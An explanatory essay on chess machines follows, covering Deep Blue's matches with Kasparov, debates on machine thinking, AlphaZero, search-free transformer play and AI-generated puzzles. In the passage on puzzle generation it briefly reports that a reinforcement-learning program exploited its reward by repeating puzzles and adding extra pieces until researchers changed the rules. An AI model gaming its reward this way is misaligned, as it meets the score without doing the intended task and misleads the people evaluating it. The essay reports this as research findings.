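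Levy and Hyatt both forecast well at first and badly later. Levy was off by three years when he extended a line through past ratings. Three years later he relied on his own judgement and was off by 17. Hyatt's forecasts in 1984 and 1989 were each off by three years. His bad forecast came in 1993, after he had spent a long time studying his program's mistakes and concluded that programs needed far better chess knowledge before they could beat a champion. His example was the isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawn in its way and no friendly pawn beside it to defend it. Hyatt could usually tell whether such a pawn would win or lose the game, but his program could not, and it could not search far enough ahead to find out.

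He was right about the weakness, but a machine could beat Kasparov without first correcting everything a human expert found wrong with its play. The goal seemed further away to someone judging by these faults than to someone judging by ratings. Ratings reflected the games that programs won despite their faults, though a trend in ratings could still mislead, as it did when Hsu and colleagues used one to predict a rating of 3400.

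Kasparov made a similar mistake, though he was better informed than most. When Hsu's team told him about the planned machine, he conceded that a billion positions a second might be enough to beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the best players to prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses, as Levy had done successfully in 1978 and 1984. Deep Blue later beat him while searching about a tenth as many positions per second.

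## How did Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and how did observers explain the result?

IBM hired Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell in 1989 to continue the work they had begun with Deep Thought. Their new machine, Deep Blue, lost a six-game match to Kasparov in February 1996 and won a second in May 1997. Some people who played down the second result said the match was unfair, and others said the better player had lost. A third group accepted the win but denied that it had anything to do with thinking. Evidence against one of these explanations often has no bearing on the others, and Kasparov has offered all three at various times.

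### The machine of 1997

Deep Blue was a 30-processor IBM computer that controlled 480 chess chips, according to its designers (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the other 29. These searched a little further and passed their positions to the chips, which searched the last few plies and evaluated the results. Each chip could examine at least two million positions a second, so together they could in theory have reached the billion that Hsu had planned in 1990. They averaged about 126 million in the match because a single search is hard to divide among hundreds of chips without leaving many idle. The 200 million that IBM advertised was closer to the machine's speed in quiet positions.

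IBM later published the machine's logs. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, compared some of them with a modern program's analysis, and in his examples Deep Blue reached ten to twelve plies in about three minutes. It searched some lines much further. Deep Blue refined Deep Thought's method of extending forced lines by giving each side credit for forced and forcing moves and adding plies when enough credit had accumulated.

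The evaluation function was a sum of weighted features, as in Shannon's formula, but it covered about 8,000 patterns. The designers set most of the values by hand. Circuits on the chips detected the patterns in parallel, so adding chess knowledge did not slow the search. Some values also changed with the position. For example, a bishop could be worth more with one pawn arrangement than another.

Much of this knowledge came from Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster who joined the project full-time in August 1996. Benjamin knew very well how computers go wrong. Müller and Schaeffer (2018) report in *Man Versus Machine* that he won 14 and drew five of his 19 games against computers in the annual Harvard Cup before 1995. Sadler adds in *Deep Blue rediscovered* that the team wrote software to help Benjamin study the machine's play, and tools that could automatically tune parts of the evaluation.

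Benjamin and other grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, each with a move the machine could play without searching. In positions outside the book, the machine gave a bonus to moves that had done well in a database of 700,000 grandmaster games.

### The first match

Kasparov had good reason to be confident. He had beaten 32 chess computers at once in 1985, according to strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*, and had won both his games against Deep Thought in 1989. But in the first game of their 1996 match in Philadelphia, Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning champion under tournament conditions.

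After losing the first game, Kasparov studied the program's play and found weaknesses in it, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* by Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who followed both matches. He won three of the other five games and drew two, for a score of 4–2. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, C. J. Tan of IBM reported Kasparov's remark that losing the first game was the best thing that ever happened to him, because it made him change his strategy in time. The recovery may have hurt him later. Sadler notes that Kasparov admitted in his 2017 book, *Deep Thinking*, that he had given his own play too much credit for the last two wins.

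### The rematch

Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in New York. Deep Blue was about twice as fast as in 1996, but nobody outside IBM knew how much else had changed.

| Game | White | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | He gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and his advancing pawns decided the ending |
| 2 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Kasparov played passively and resigned a position he might have drawn |
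| 3 | Kasparov | Draw | He gave up a pawn for pressure that led nowhere |
| 4 | Deep Blue | Draw | He missed at least one win in the ending |
| 5 | Kasparov | Draw | Deep Blue escaped from a worse ending by giving check repeatedly |
| 6 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Kasparov allowed a knight sacrifice on move 8 and resigned on move 19 |

Kasparov's plan resembled the one David Levy had used in 1978. He chose quiet openings he rarely played, hoping to take the machine out of its opening book and into blocked positions where calculation counts for less. Müller and Schaeffer list blocked positions among the known weaknesses of the programs of the time, along with sacrifices that pay off slowly. The plan worked in the first game. But Deep Blue's designers had written evaluation terms to address these weaknesses, and the plan also kept Kasparov away from the sharp positions he played best. In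 an interview 27 years later, reported in Doggers's *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, he called his preparation very poor and said the style he had chosen was not his own.

The last game looks like a simple blunder by Kasparov, and Schaeffer and Plaat guessed that he had played two familiar moves in the wrong order. Kasparov instead told Doggers that he had seen a commercial program retreat its knight in this position, and that he "just believed it would never take on e6". He was relying on computers' tendency not to give up a piece for a long-term attack. But Hsu and Benjamin have both said that the move had been in Deep Blue's opening book for weeks, so the machine did not have to evaluate the sacrifice itself.

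The position was not hopeless in theory either. The Spectator (1997) pointed out that the grandmaster Gennady Timoshenko had risked the same line against a computer-assisted opponent and, in his analysis published that March, had concluded that Black had enough ways to defend. Kasparov had apparently not read it. He told Doggers that when he saw the sacrifice, he knew the game was over and wanted to finish as soon as possible.

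### Did a person help the machine?

By then Kasparov had been suspicious for a week. On move 37 of the second game, Deep Blue could have used its queen to win two or three pawns, and he expected a computer to take them. Instead it played a quiet bishop move that left him no counterplay. Eight moves later it made a rook move that seemed to let him escape with perpetual check, an endless series of checks that makes the game a draw. Kasparov assumed the machine could not have overlooked this, and he resigned. His team told him about the missed draw over lunch the next day.

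Kasparov could not see how one player could produce both moves. After the third game he told the audience that only the best players in the world could have found the bishop move, and he suggested that people might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue.

Schaeffer and Plaat explain both moves by search depth. Deep Blue first rated winning the pawns highest, but the score for that move fell as it searched further. It was programmed to take extra time when this happened, so it spent about 15 minutes instead of the usual three and found that the bishop move kept its advantage without giving Kasparov counterplay. The search was deep enough to find this, but the perpetual check lay a few plies beyond it. A machine that searches to a limited depth can easily look brilliant on one move and miss something important on another. According to Doggers, Hsu later blamed the missed draw on a bug, which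 also would not have required human intervention.

The missed draw is also poor evidence of human help, because a grandmaster secretly correcting the machine should have tried to avoid it. Silver's program, Komodo 8, quickly cut its estimate of White's advantage from about two pawns to 0.4 once the rook move was played, and he concluded that Kasparov could have drawn. A reader replied that a deeper search with the same program shows White escaping the checks with an extra pawn, so the position may not have been a draw.

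On move 26 of that game, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to open a second front, which the British grandmaster John Nunn called stunning for a computer. None of the home programs he tried found the move in the time available. The log that Silver prints shows Deep Blue briefly switching to a bishop move, although he writes that it never considered anything else. At ten plies the bishop move scored 0.45 of a pawn and the push 0.41. At eleven plies the push was ahead again, by 0.46 to 0.43. One of the machine's most human-looking moves therefore depended on a few hundredths of a pawn. The chess program Komodo 8 rates the bishop move higher.

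IBM published these logs itself, so they cannot rule out tampering. But the case for human help rested only on moves that looked too good or too bad for a computer, and the search explains both. Kasparov has changed his position more than once. He repeated his accusation at the closing press conference, but within weeks of the match he praised the machine for "a very human sense of danger". *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (Schaeffer, 2017) quotes his verdict in *Deep Thinking* on whether Deep Blue cheated as "my answer is now 'no.'" Yet some years later he told Doggers that IBM had still not properly explained the bishop move, and left it at "I say this, they say that."

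### Objections to the conditions

Kasparov also had complaints that did not depend on IBM having cheated. He told Doggers that IBM was both a player and the organiser. He had asked for the machine's earlier games, and IBM agreed, but the contract covered only games from official competitions and the new machine had played none. IBM's team could study his whole career. He said the machine had crashed more than once during play, and he thought a crash should end the game. He also said IBM had posted a Russian-speaking guard near his rest room to overhear him. He had no rest day between the fifth and sixth games.

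The missing games are the most serious of these complaints, because grandmasters prepare for particular opponents and Kasparov had used what he learned about Deep Blue to come back and win the first match. But he blamed himself for signing the contract, which he said was almost the same as the one for Philadelphia, where he won. The conditions are a reason not to treat the score as a measure of who would win with equal preparation. Still, a machine beat the champion in a match he had agreed to play, and his 1989 claim that he would never lose to a machine did not depend on how well he could prepare.

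A rematch could have answered the complaint. In a statement quoted by HackerNoon, Kasparov asked for one that autumn, "winner take all", with an independent organiser. IBM refused and retired the machine. Campbell later said the team had achieved its goal and it was time to work on other things.

### Was Deep Blue the stronger player?

Many chess players thought the weaker player had won. *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov*, an opinion piece published in The Christian Science Monitor a few days after the match, argued that Kasparov had been the better strategist. Vladimir Kramnik, who took the title from him in 2000, wrote in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that he was "absolutely convinced" Kasparov was still much stronger, and Kasparov says the same.

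The score doesn't show whether Deep Blue was the stronger player. Under the Elo formula, 3½ out of 6 corresponds to an advantage of about 58 rating points, but with so few games, the result is compatible with anything from a machine some 150 points weaker than Kasparov to one 300 points stronger. If Kasparov was 100 points stronger and half of all games between them were draws, he would win 39% of games and lose 11%, but would still lose a six-game match about one time in twelve.

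Later matches against programs on ordinary commercial computers provide better evidence.

| Year | Human player | Program | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Michael Adams, ranked seventh in the world | Hydra (special hardware) | ½–5½ |
| 2006 | Kramnik, world champion | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

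While preparing for his first match, Kramnik went through the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop and was shocked to find that it played better than Deep Blue. In positions that required calculation, the two programs chose the same move nine times out of ten, and in quieter positions Fritz usually chose a slightly better one. If he was right, Deep Blue was weaker than a program that could only draw with the champion five years later. This suggests that Kasparov was the better player in 1997.

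The comparison is flawed, though, because Kramnik had practised against a copy of Fritz for months before the 2002 match, and its programmers had to leave it unchanged. Kasparov was denied that kind of preparation, so the 4–4 score shows how a champion does against a machine he knows well. Kasparov was probably somewhat stronger than Deep Blue, but not by enough to make its win a fluke.

Nobody could say this for long, because teams of three programs beat teams of three grandmasters by 8½–3½ in 2004 and 8–4 in 2005. In the 2005 event, Ruslan Ponomariov won what seems to be the last game a human has taken from a leading program under normal conditions. Kramnik lost one of his 2006 games by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. Unlike human players, programs do not make such mistakes, and Kasparov has given this as the main reason why they win, though a supporter could call Kramnik's loss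 bad luck too.

The date of the machines' victory therefore depends on the standard. A machine first beat the champion in a match in 1997, but machines became clearly stronger than the best players only around 2005 or 2006. The average answer in the 1989 survey, 2005, fits the second standard, although the survey asked about the first.

### Winning without thinking

The best-known denials that Deep Blue was thinking came before it won a match against Kasparov. In February 1996, after the Philadelphia match, the New York Times asked several scholars what it meant that the machine had won one game. The article, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, quotes Douglas Hofstadter: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He did not think less of Kasparov, but said a chess player could bypass deep thinking "the way you can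 fly without flapping your wings".

The philosopher John Searle was more dismissive, calling chess mathematically trivial because both players have perfect information and every position has a best move. He said a machine that played chess better than people was no more important than a pocket calculator that added better than they did. He asked whether the computer worried about its next move, or about whether its wife was bored by the length of the games, because he thought human intelligence required consciousness.

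Searle's mathematical point is weak, because Deep Blue could not calculate the best move and had to estimate, as people do. His point about consciousness is stronger, but it isn't specific to chess. If thinking requires consciousness and skill is no evidence of consciousness, then no chess result could have been evidence that the machine was thinking.

Herbert Simon disagreed in the same article. He said that any computer thinks to some degree if it searches selectively for an answer. Deep Blue combined selectivity with brute force, in different proportions from a person, and he would call that thinking. After the 1997 match, he and Toshinori Munakata argued in the article by Seirawan and colleagues that chess knowledge was the main reason for the machine's improvement. They estimated that each extra ply multiplied its work by only four or five. Doubling the speed would then add at most half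 a ply, yet the grandmasters who watched saw the whole character of its play change. They credited a larger opening book, better evaluation, and an ability to weigh features according to the kind of position.

The match results are roughly consistent with Simon and Munakata's explanation. Under the Elo formula, Deep Blue performed about 120 points below Kasparov in 1996 and 58 above him in 1997, an improvement of nearly 180. Searching one ply deeper has been measured to add about 84 to 200 points, so doubling the speed accounts for somewhere between 40 and 100 points of the improvement. Better knowledge could explain the rest, but so could Kasparov's poor form, and six games are too few to tell which. Campbell and his colleagues' later description of the evaluation function also confirms much of what Simon and Munakata had inferred from outside.

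But this explains only the improvement since 1996, when Deep Blue already played at grandmaster strength, mostly because of search. Simon also used the word "selectivity" too loosely. Alpha-beta search rules out moves by calculation, while a grandmaster usually never thinks of them. The bishop move that most impressed Kasparov also came from extra searching.

Yasser Seirawan took the opposite side in his half of that article, "Still No Match for the Human Brain". He wrote that computers are "really quite dumb" and that none could match even the simplest human thought. He was partly joking, since he added, "How's that for smug?" But he also called chess the sternest test of our mental faculties and accepted that Deep Blue had matched those faculties by calculation. These claims are consistent only if a test that is stern for people can be easy for a machine that works differently. That view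 is reasonable, though he didn't state it, and it makes chess a bad test for machines.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, gave the fullest answer to people who dismissed the machine as a mere calculator, in the New York Times three days after the match. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the original long version of the article, McDermott (1997) agreed that the machine was not really intelligent, but his reason was that it was too narrow. It could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game afterwards. He rejected the argument that it could not be intelligent because it searched "blindly". He wrote that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it from small steps that are not intelligent themselves, and that this must be true of brains too, since no single neuron understands anything.

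McDermott also asked how people knew that grandmasters do not search millions of positions. They usually answered that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but he pointed out that people are unaware of most of what their brains do. He thought grandmasters probably do work differently, perhaps by comparing a position with some 10,000 they have studied. But if a computer did the same, he argued, its log would show it laboriously checking 10,000 positions, and people would call that blind too. He concluded that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying "an airplane doesn't ...".

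Hofstadter had used almost the same comparison fifteen months earlier to reach the opposite conclusion. He likened thinking to flapping, one way of getting a result that a machine could get by other means, while McDermott likened it to flying, the result itself. The comparison cannot show which of them was right. People agree that staying in the air under control counts as flight, however the aircraft does it, but Hofstadter and McDermott disagreed about whether making good moves is enough to count as thinking about chess.

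McDermott's argument about small steps does not rely on the comparison, and it counters the claim that calculation can never amount to thought because each step is mindless. But it does not refute Searle, because McDermott assumed that if an unconscious process in a person produces intelligent results, a program that produces essentially the same results is intelligent too. Searle would reject that assumption, because he did not accept results as proof.

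### Who changed their standard?

Hofstadter and Searle spoke after Deep Blue first beat Kasparov in a single game, and the others in the table spoke after it won the match.

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | 1979: a program that could beat anyone would need general intelligence | 1996: chess does not require thought | His standard, as he openly said |
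| Searle | 1980: running a program is not enough for understanding | 1996: Deep Blue is like a calculator, and intelligence requires consciousness | Nothing important |
| Simon | 1996: Deep Blue thinks, by combining brute force with selectivity | 1997: knowledge explains most of its improvement | The emphasis, but not his standard |
| McDermott | 1996: computers would need many years to challenge the best players | 1997: Deep Blue is at most "a little bit" intelligent, because it is so narrow | His forecast |
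| Seirawan | 1997, before the match: Kasparov would win easily | 1997: the machine won by calculation and is still "dumb" | His forecast |
| Kramnik | Before each match: Kasparov would win | 2018: Kasparov was still the stronger player | Very little |
| Kasparov | 1996: Deep Blue showed the first signs of intelligence he had sensed in a machine | 27 years after the match: it was "as intelligent as your alarm clock" | His view of the machine |

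McDermott and Seirawan were wrong about when a machine would win, and both admitted it. Neither had promised to call the winner intelligent, so they did not change their standard for intelligence. Searle had made his main argument long before Deep Blue existed. He imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word, and the argument would apply equally to a perfect chess program.

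Hofstadter changed his standard before any machine had won a match against the champion, though he could already see it coming. The Times reported that a decade of progress by computers had persuaded him. He now placed chess below music and literature, which he said require a soul, and he did not hide the change. In the same article Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, half-jokingly predicted that others would change their standards too. He asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or a tax return that survives an audit.

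Kasparov's change is harder to classify. He had never treated winning at chess as a test of intelligence, and in 1989 asked instead whether a machine could write a novel or conduct an interview. But in 1996 he and his computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, inferred intelligence from the way Deep Blue played. Kasparov later withdrew that inference, even though the machine had since improved at chess. Kasparov (2017), in *Garry Kasparov*, a commentary for Fortune, still called it "conclusive proof" that machines could surpass people at complex cognitive tasks. By the time he spoke to Doggers, he said it had never been about intelligence, only "massive brute force".

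This fits Turing's remark that people see little intelligence in behaviour they can explain. In 1996 his opponent's moves surprised Kasparov, but by the later interview he had spent decades learning how such programs work and losing to better ones. *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) quotes his latest view, from an interview with the Washington Post. He said that things people find hard, such as chess, "turn out to be relatively easy for machines", while what a toddler does without effort is extraordinarily difficult to automate.

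## Which abilities were chess machines said to lack after 1997, and what became of those claims?

After Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, people who still thought chess machines lacked something had to say what it was. They repeatedly made four claims: chess machines only calculate, they do not understand the game, they are not creative and have nothing to teach, and a person working with a machine is better than a machine alone. Some of these claims are older than Deep Blue's win, so people who repeated them afterwards were not necessarily changing their standard. But the claims mostly concerned programs built like Deep Blue, and chess programs have changed a great deal since.

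### "It only calculates"

Kasparov's description of Deep Blue as "massive brute force" was roughly right, but it does not fit AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in December 2017. AlphaZero began with the rules of chess but no human games, opening book or table of piece values. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), who extended the program in *Diversifying AI*, explain how it works. A neural network, which is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability, a first guess at how promising the move is. It also estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

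The program then follows many lines of play, one at a time. At each position along a line, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of earlier lines through that move, and P is the network's probability for it. N is the number of times the search has reached the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and C controls how much it explores. Suppose C is 1 and N is 100. Move A has 80 tries, an average of 0.3 and a probability of 0.6, and move B has 20 tries, an average of 0.2 and a probability of 0.4. Move A gets 0.3 + 6/81, or 0.37, and move B gets 0.2 + 4/21, or 0.39. The search therefore tries B next, even though its average is lower, because it has tried B less often.

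AlphaZero's network starts with random numbers and improves by playing against itself. After each game, training shifts its estimates towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards how often the search tried each move. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and the next search starts from better guesses.

This is selective search, as Shannon had recommended, but the program learns for itself what to ignore. Simon and Munakata had said in 1997 that a machine would have to do this. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, roughly one two-thousandth of Deep Blue's average, yet AlphaZero won a match against Stockfish, the leading conventional program. But it did need to calculate. Zahavy and colleagues report that it plays about 1,000 rating points worse if it just picks the move its network rates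 most likely. Under the Elo formula, that version would score about three points in a thousand games against the full program.

Another DeepMind group removed the search altogether in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). They took positions from ten million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending a twentieth of a second on each. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict these estimates. The network plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking further ahead.

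The largest version reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Lichess ratings are not equivalent to FIDE ratings. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the lower rating against programs: people resign positions that the network might have failed to win, the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

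The network also had some help. Its input was only the current position, so a separate check flagged any move that would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. When the network rated all of its top five moves as more than 99% certain to win, it could switch between plans without finishing the game, so Stockfish checked the position and chose among the five. Stockfish stepped in only once the network had an overwhelming advantage, so its help does not explain how the network gained that advantage.

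A stronger objection is that Stockfish had done the calculating in advance, since labelling the data took the equivalent of about 8,860 days on a single processor. But the network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers. It had turned a large amount of past calculation into something more like judgement, much as human masters do over years of play.

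These results refute the claim that a machine can play well only by examining huge numbers of positions. Search is still necessary for the very best play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. Both programs search. Some people who make the claim mean only that everything a computer does is arithmetic, which is true of any program, so no chess result could refute it.

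### "It does not understand"

The most concrete version of this claim came before Deep Blue's win, in the mathematician Roger Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The book discusses a position in which a chain of blocked pawns keeps out Black's much stronger army. White can draw by leaving the chain alone, but the computer Deep Thought used one of the pawns to capture a rook, which broke the barrier and lost the game. According to a review in Plus Magazine, Penrose thought some things obvious to a person, including what such a barrier implies, "could never be discovered by a computer". He based this on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The theorem doesn't support his claim about chess, because chess is finite and a computer could in principle work out every position.

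In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published another blocked position and asked the public to solve it. White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and some pawns. But Black can move only the bishops, all of which are on dark squares. White can keep moving the king on light squares until the game is drawn under the fifty-move rule, which applies when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes James Tagg, who led the institute, telling the Telegraph that the puzzle needed "far too many" calculations for supercomputers of the time.

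Chess programs did misjudge the position. In ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), Frederic Friedel reported that an old version of Fritz put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, while Houdini, a stronger program, searched 34 plies and gave Black an advantage of 24.91. The evaluation function counted the extra pieces even though they could do nothing useful. A search could correct this only by reaching the draw, 100 plies away, and the three bishops had an enormous number of pointless moves along the way. When Friedel removed two of the bishops, which made the search much smaller, the same old Fritz found the draw within seconds.

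A wrong score does not always lead to a wrong move. Friedel expected programs playing White to hold the draw easily, because they only had to avoid taking a rook or advancing one particular pawn. He had not tested this on older programs. He thought a puzzle he had published in 1992 was a better test, because White is far behind in material and can draw only by giving up more, so a program that evaluates positions by material picks a losing move.

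Zahavy and colleagues later tested whether AlphaZero could learn to judge such positions. They collected 53, including Penrose's positions and variations on them, and counted a position as solved if the program's estimate was close to the true result. The versions of AlphaZero in this table had a shortened training run.

| Positions used in training | Positions in the test | Solved |
|---|---|---|
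| Only those from ordinary games against itself | All 53 | 3.64% |
| Games that also started from the test positions, without the answers | All 53 | 96.23% |
| Games that also started from 36 of the positions, chosen at random | The other 17 | 88.24% |
| Games that also started from 36 positions, leaving out one Penrose position and its variations | The 17 left out | 11.76% |

The second row shows that AlphaZero could find the answers by trial and error, without anyone explaining what a barrier was. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that there was nothing "incomputable" about these positions. But the last row gives the critics some support, because the program solved only two of the 17 positions that differed from its training examples, whereas a person who has understood one blocked position can usually recognise another with a different arrangement of pawns. More training and computing only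 partly helped. After a full training run and with a much longer search, AlphaZero solved about 45% of the original set, and Stockfish 15 solved about 57% with 20 minutes per position.

Blocked positions have also affected real games. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading program, in an online blitz game by closing the position and letting the machine overreach. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game between two programs in which Leela, using a transformer network, drew from a lost position by building a fortress (a defence that the stronger side cannot break). Stockfish scored the position at +7 after examining 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning, for more than 100 moves. The game shows that a machine could recognise a fortress that a deep search had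 missed. However, the team that trained Leela's network wrote the paper and chose the example, so this one game does not establish that the network usually judges fortresses well.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's network, even though the network had never seen a human game. This shows that the network contains information about these concepts, but not that the program uses them as people do.

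Penrose was wrong to claim that no computer could discover what a barrier implies. The narrower claim that strong programs misjudge some positions an ordinary player judges correctly was still true when Zahavy and colleagues tested them in 2023. Neither result shows whether the machine understands anything in Penrose's sense, because he believed that understanding needs consciousness and did not propose a chess result that would show such understanding.

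### "It is not creative and has nothing to teach"

As a student in the Netherlands, Aske Plaat was taught that computers could never do anything new because they were deterministic. In his textbook *Learning to Play* (2020), he recalls finding this hard to reconcile with game programs whose moves seemed new and sometimes creative. Novelty and creativity need different evidence, because a program can teach people something new without being creative if it has simply calculated further ahead than they have.

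Players had learned from machines well before AlphaZero. Smyslov used one in 2004 to find mistakes in his own best games. But a program can point out a better move in one position without teaching the player a general idea. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract general ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. The 2023 preprint lists one grandmaster as rated between 2600 and 2700 and the other three between 2700 and 2800.

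The researchers represented a concept as a pattern of activity in the network that was stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it rejected. This produced a great many candidates. They first kept only concepts whose examples helped a weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also required a concept to fit AlphaZero's games better than games by human grandmasters.

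The grandmasters then tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying the analysis | Solved afterwards |
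|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the concepts and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to its natural square. AlphaZero first put it elsewhere, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then retreated it to the natural square. White can later give up the queen and stand better because the pawn has advanced; otherwise White would be lost. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and, after studying this concept, solved two of four new puzzles, having solved none before.

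The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because the standard error for those results, with a total gain of 11 puzzles, should be at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

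It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that anyone might start looking for strange moves after seeing a dozen strange solutions. When they taught the weaker program, they compared training on a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so the study does not show whether the grandmasters learned the concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style. Either way, strong players became better at finding moves that a machine had worked out without human examples, which is enough to refute the claim that chess machines have nothing to teach.

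The best test of creativity is making something new for people to enjoy. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained networks on about four million Lichess puzzles and then used reinforcement learning, in which a program gets a numerical reward for good results. A position earned the reward if it had only one winning move and a chess engine needed a deep search to find it. The share of positions that passed both tests rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% among Lichess puzzles. The program also exploited the reward by repeating the same puzzle or adding extra queens and knights, until the researchers changed the rules to stop it.

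Eight strong players rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3, without knowing which were which.

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Generated, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Generated, chosen with human help | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

The generated puzzles that people had helped to choose scored highest in all three columns, but their lead over the puzzles from books in creativity and counter-intuitiveness was small compared with the spread in the ratings. The generated puzzles chosen automatically scored between those from Lichess and those from books.

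Feng and colleagues describe the reactions of three outside experts as "exceptionally positive". The experts' own comments, in Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, are more mixed. All three admired a puzzle in which White leaves both rooks to be captured and then quietly moves the queen back to the corner. But they found some other puzzles trivial or unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame compositions. The grandmaster Jonathan Levitt judged the endgame puzzles "not yet at a prize-winning level".

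Machines can therefore produce chess puzzles that strong players find creative. These puzzles leave open whether machines can meet Levitt's higher standard, which has the advantage that a composition contest could test it. A critic could also credit the creativity to the people who chose the reward and the training data, but that objection would apply to any machine people build, unless the critic says how much human involvement is too much.

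### "A person with a machine beats a machine"

Kasparov was the best-known supporter of this claim. In 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 the website Playchess ran a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method was better than a strong machine alone.

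That was plausible at the time. Programs differed in their strengths, and a person could run several, notice where they disagreed and make them search those positions more deeply. Using a machine well was a skill that not every grandmaster had. Zahavy and colleagues mention a game from the 2004 world championship in which Kramnik trusted an engine's early evaluation that he was winning. His opponent, Peter Leko, had let his own engine calculate for longer and found that the line favoured him.

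Since then, people have had much less to add to the machines' play. A person helps a program only by overruling it when it is wrong, and mistaken corrections make the play worse. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move, is now the best place to look for a human advantage, because its international federation allows engines. The great majority of games in its recent world championship finals have been draws. These results don't directly compare a person and a machine together with a machine playing alone, because every player has a machine. But if some players were adding much more than others, they should be winning more often. In ordinary positions, the human contribution is probably now close to zero.

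Human help can still matter in unusual positions. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study of fortresses by the Icelandic grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, in which Leela failed to solve some positions even after a million rounds of search. Leela did better when he had it consider several candidate moves and guided it through the position in stages. People also still help with tasks that have no agreed score. In the puzzle study, the set chosen with human help scored 2.56 for fun, against 1.96 for the set the computer chose, though the first set also drew on several generating methods.

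Kasparov's claim was probably true of freestyle chess in 2005, but machines have since improved enough that it no longer holds in normal play. Unlike the other three claims, it compared two things that were both changing, so anyone repeating it should give a date.

### General language models at the chessboard

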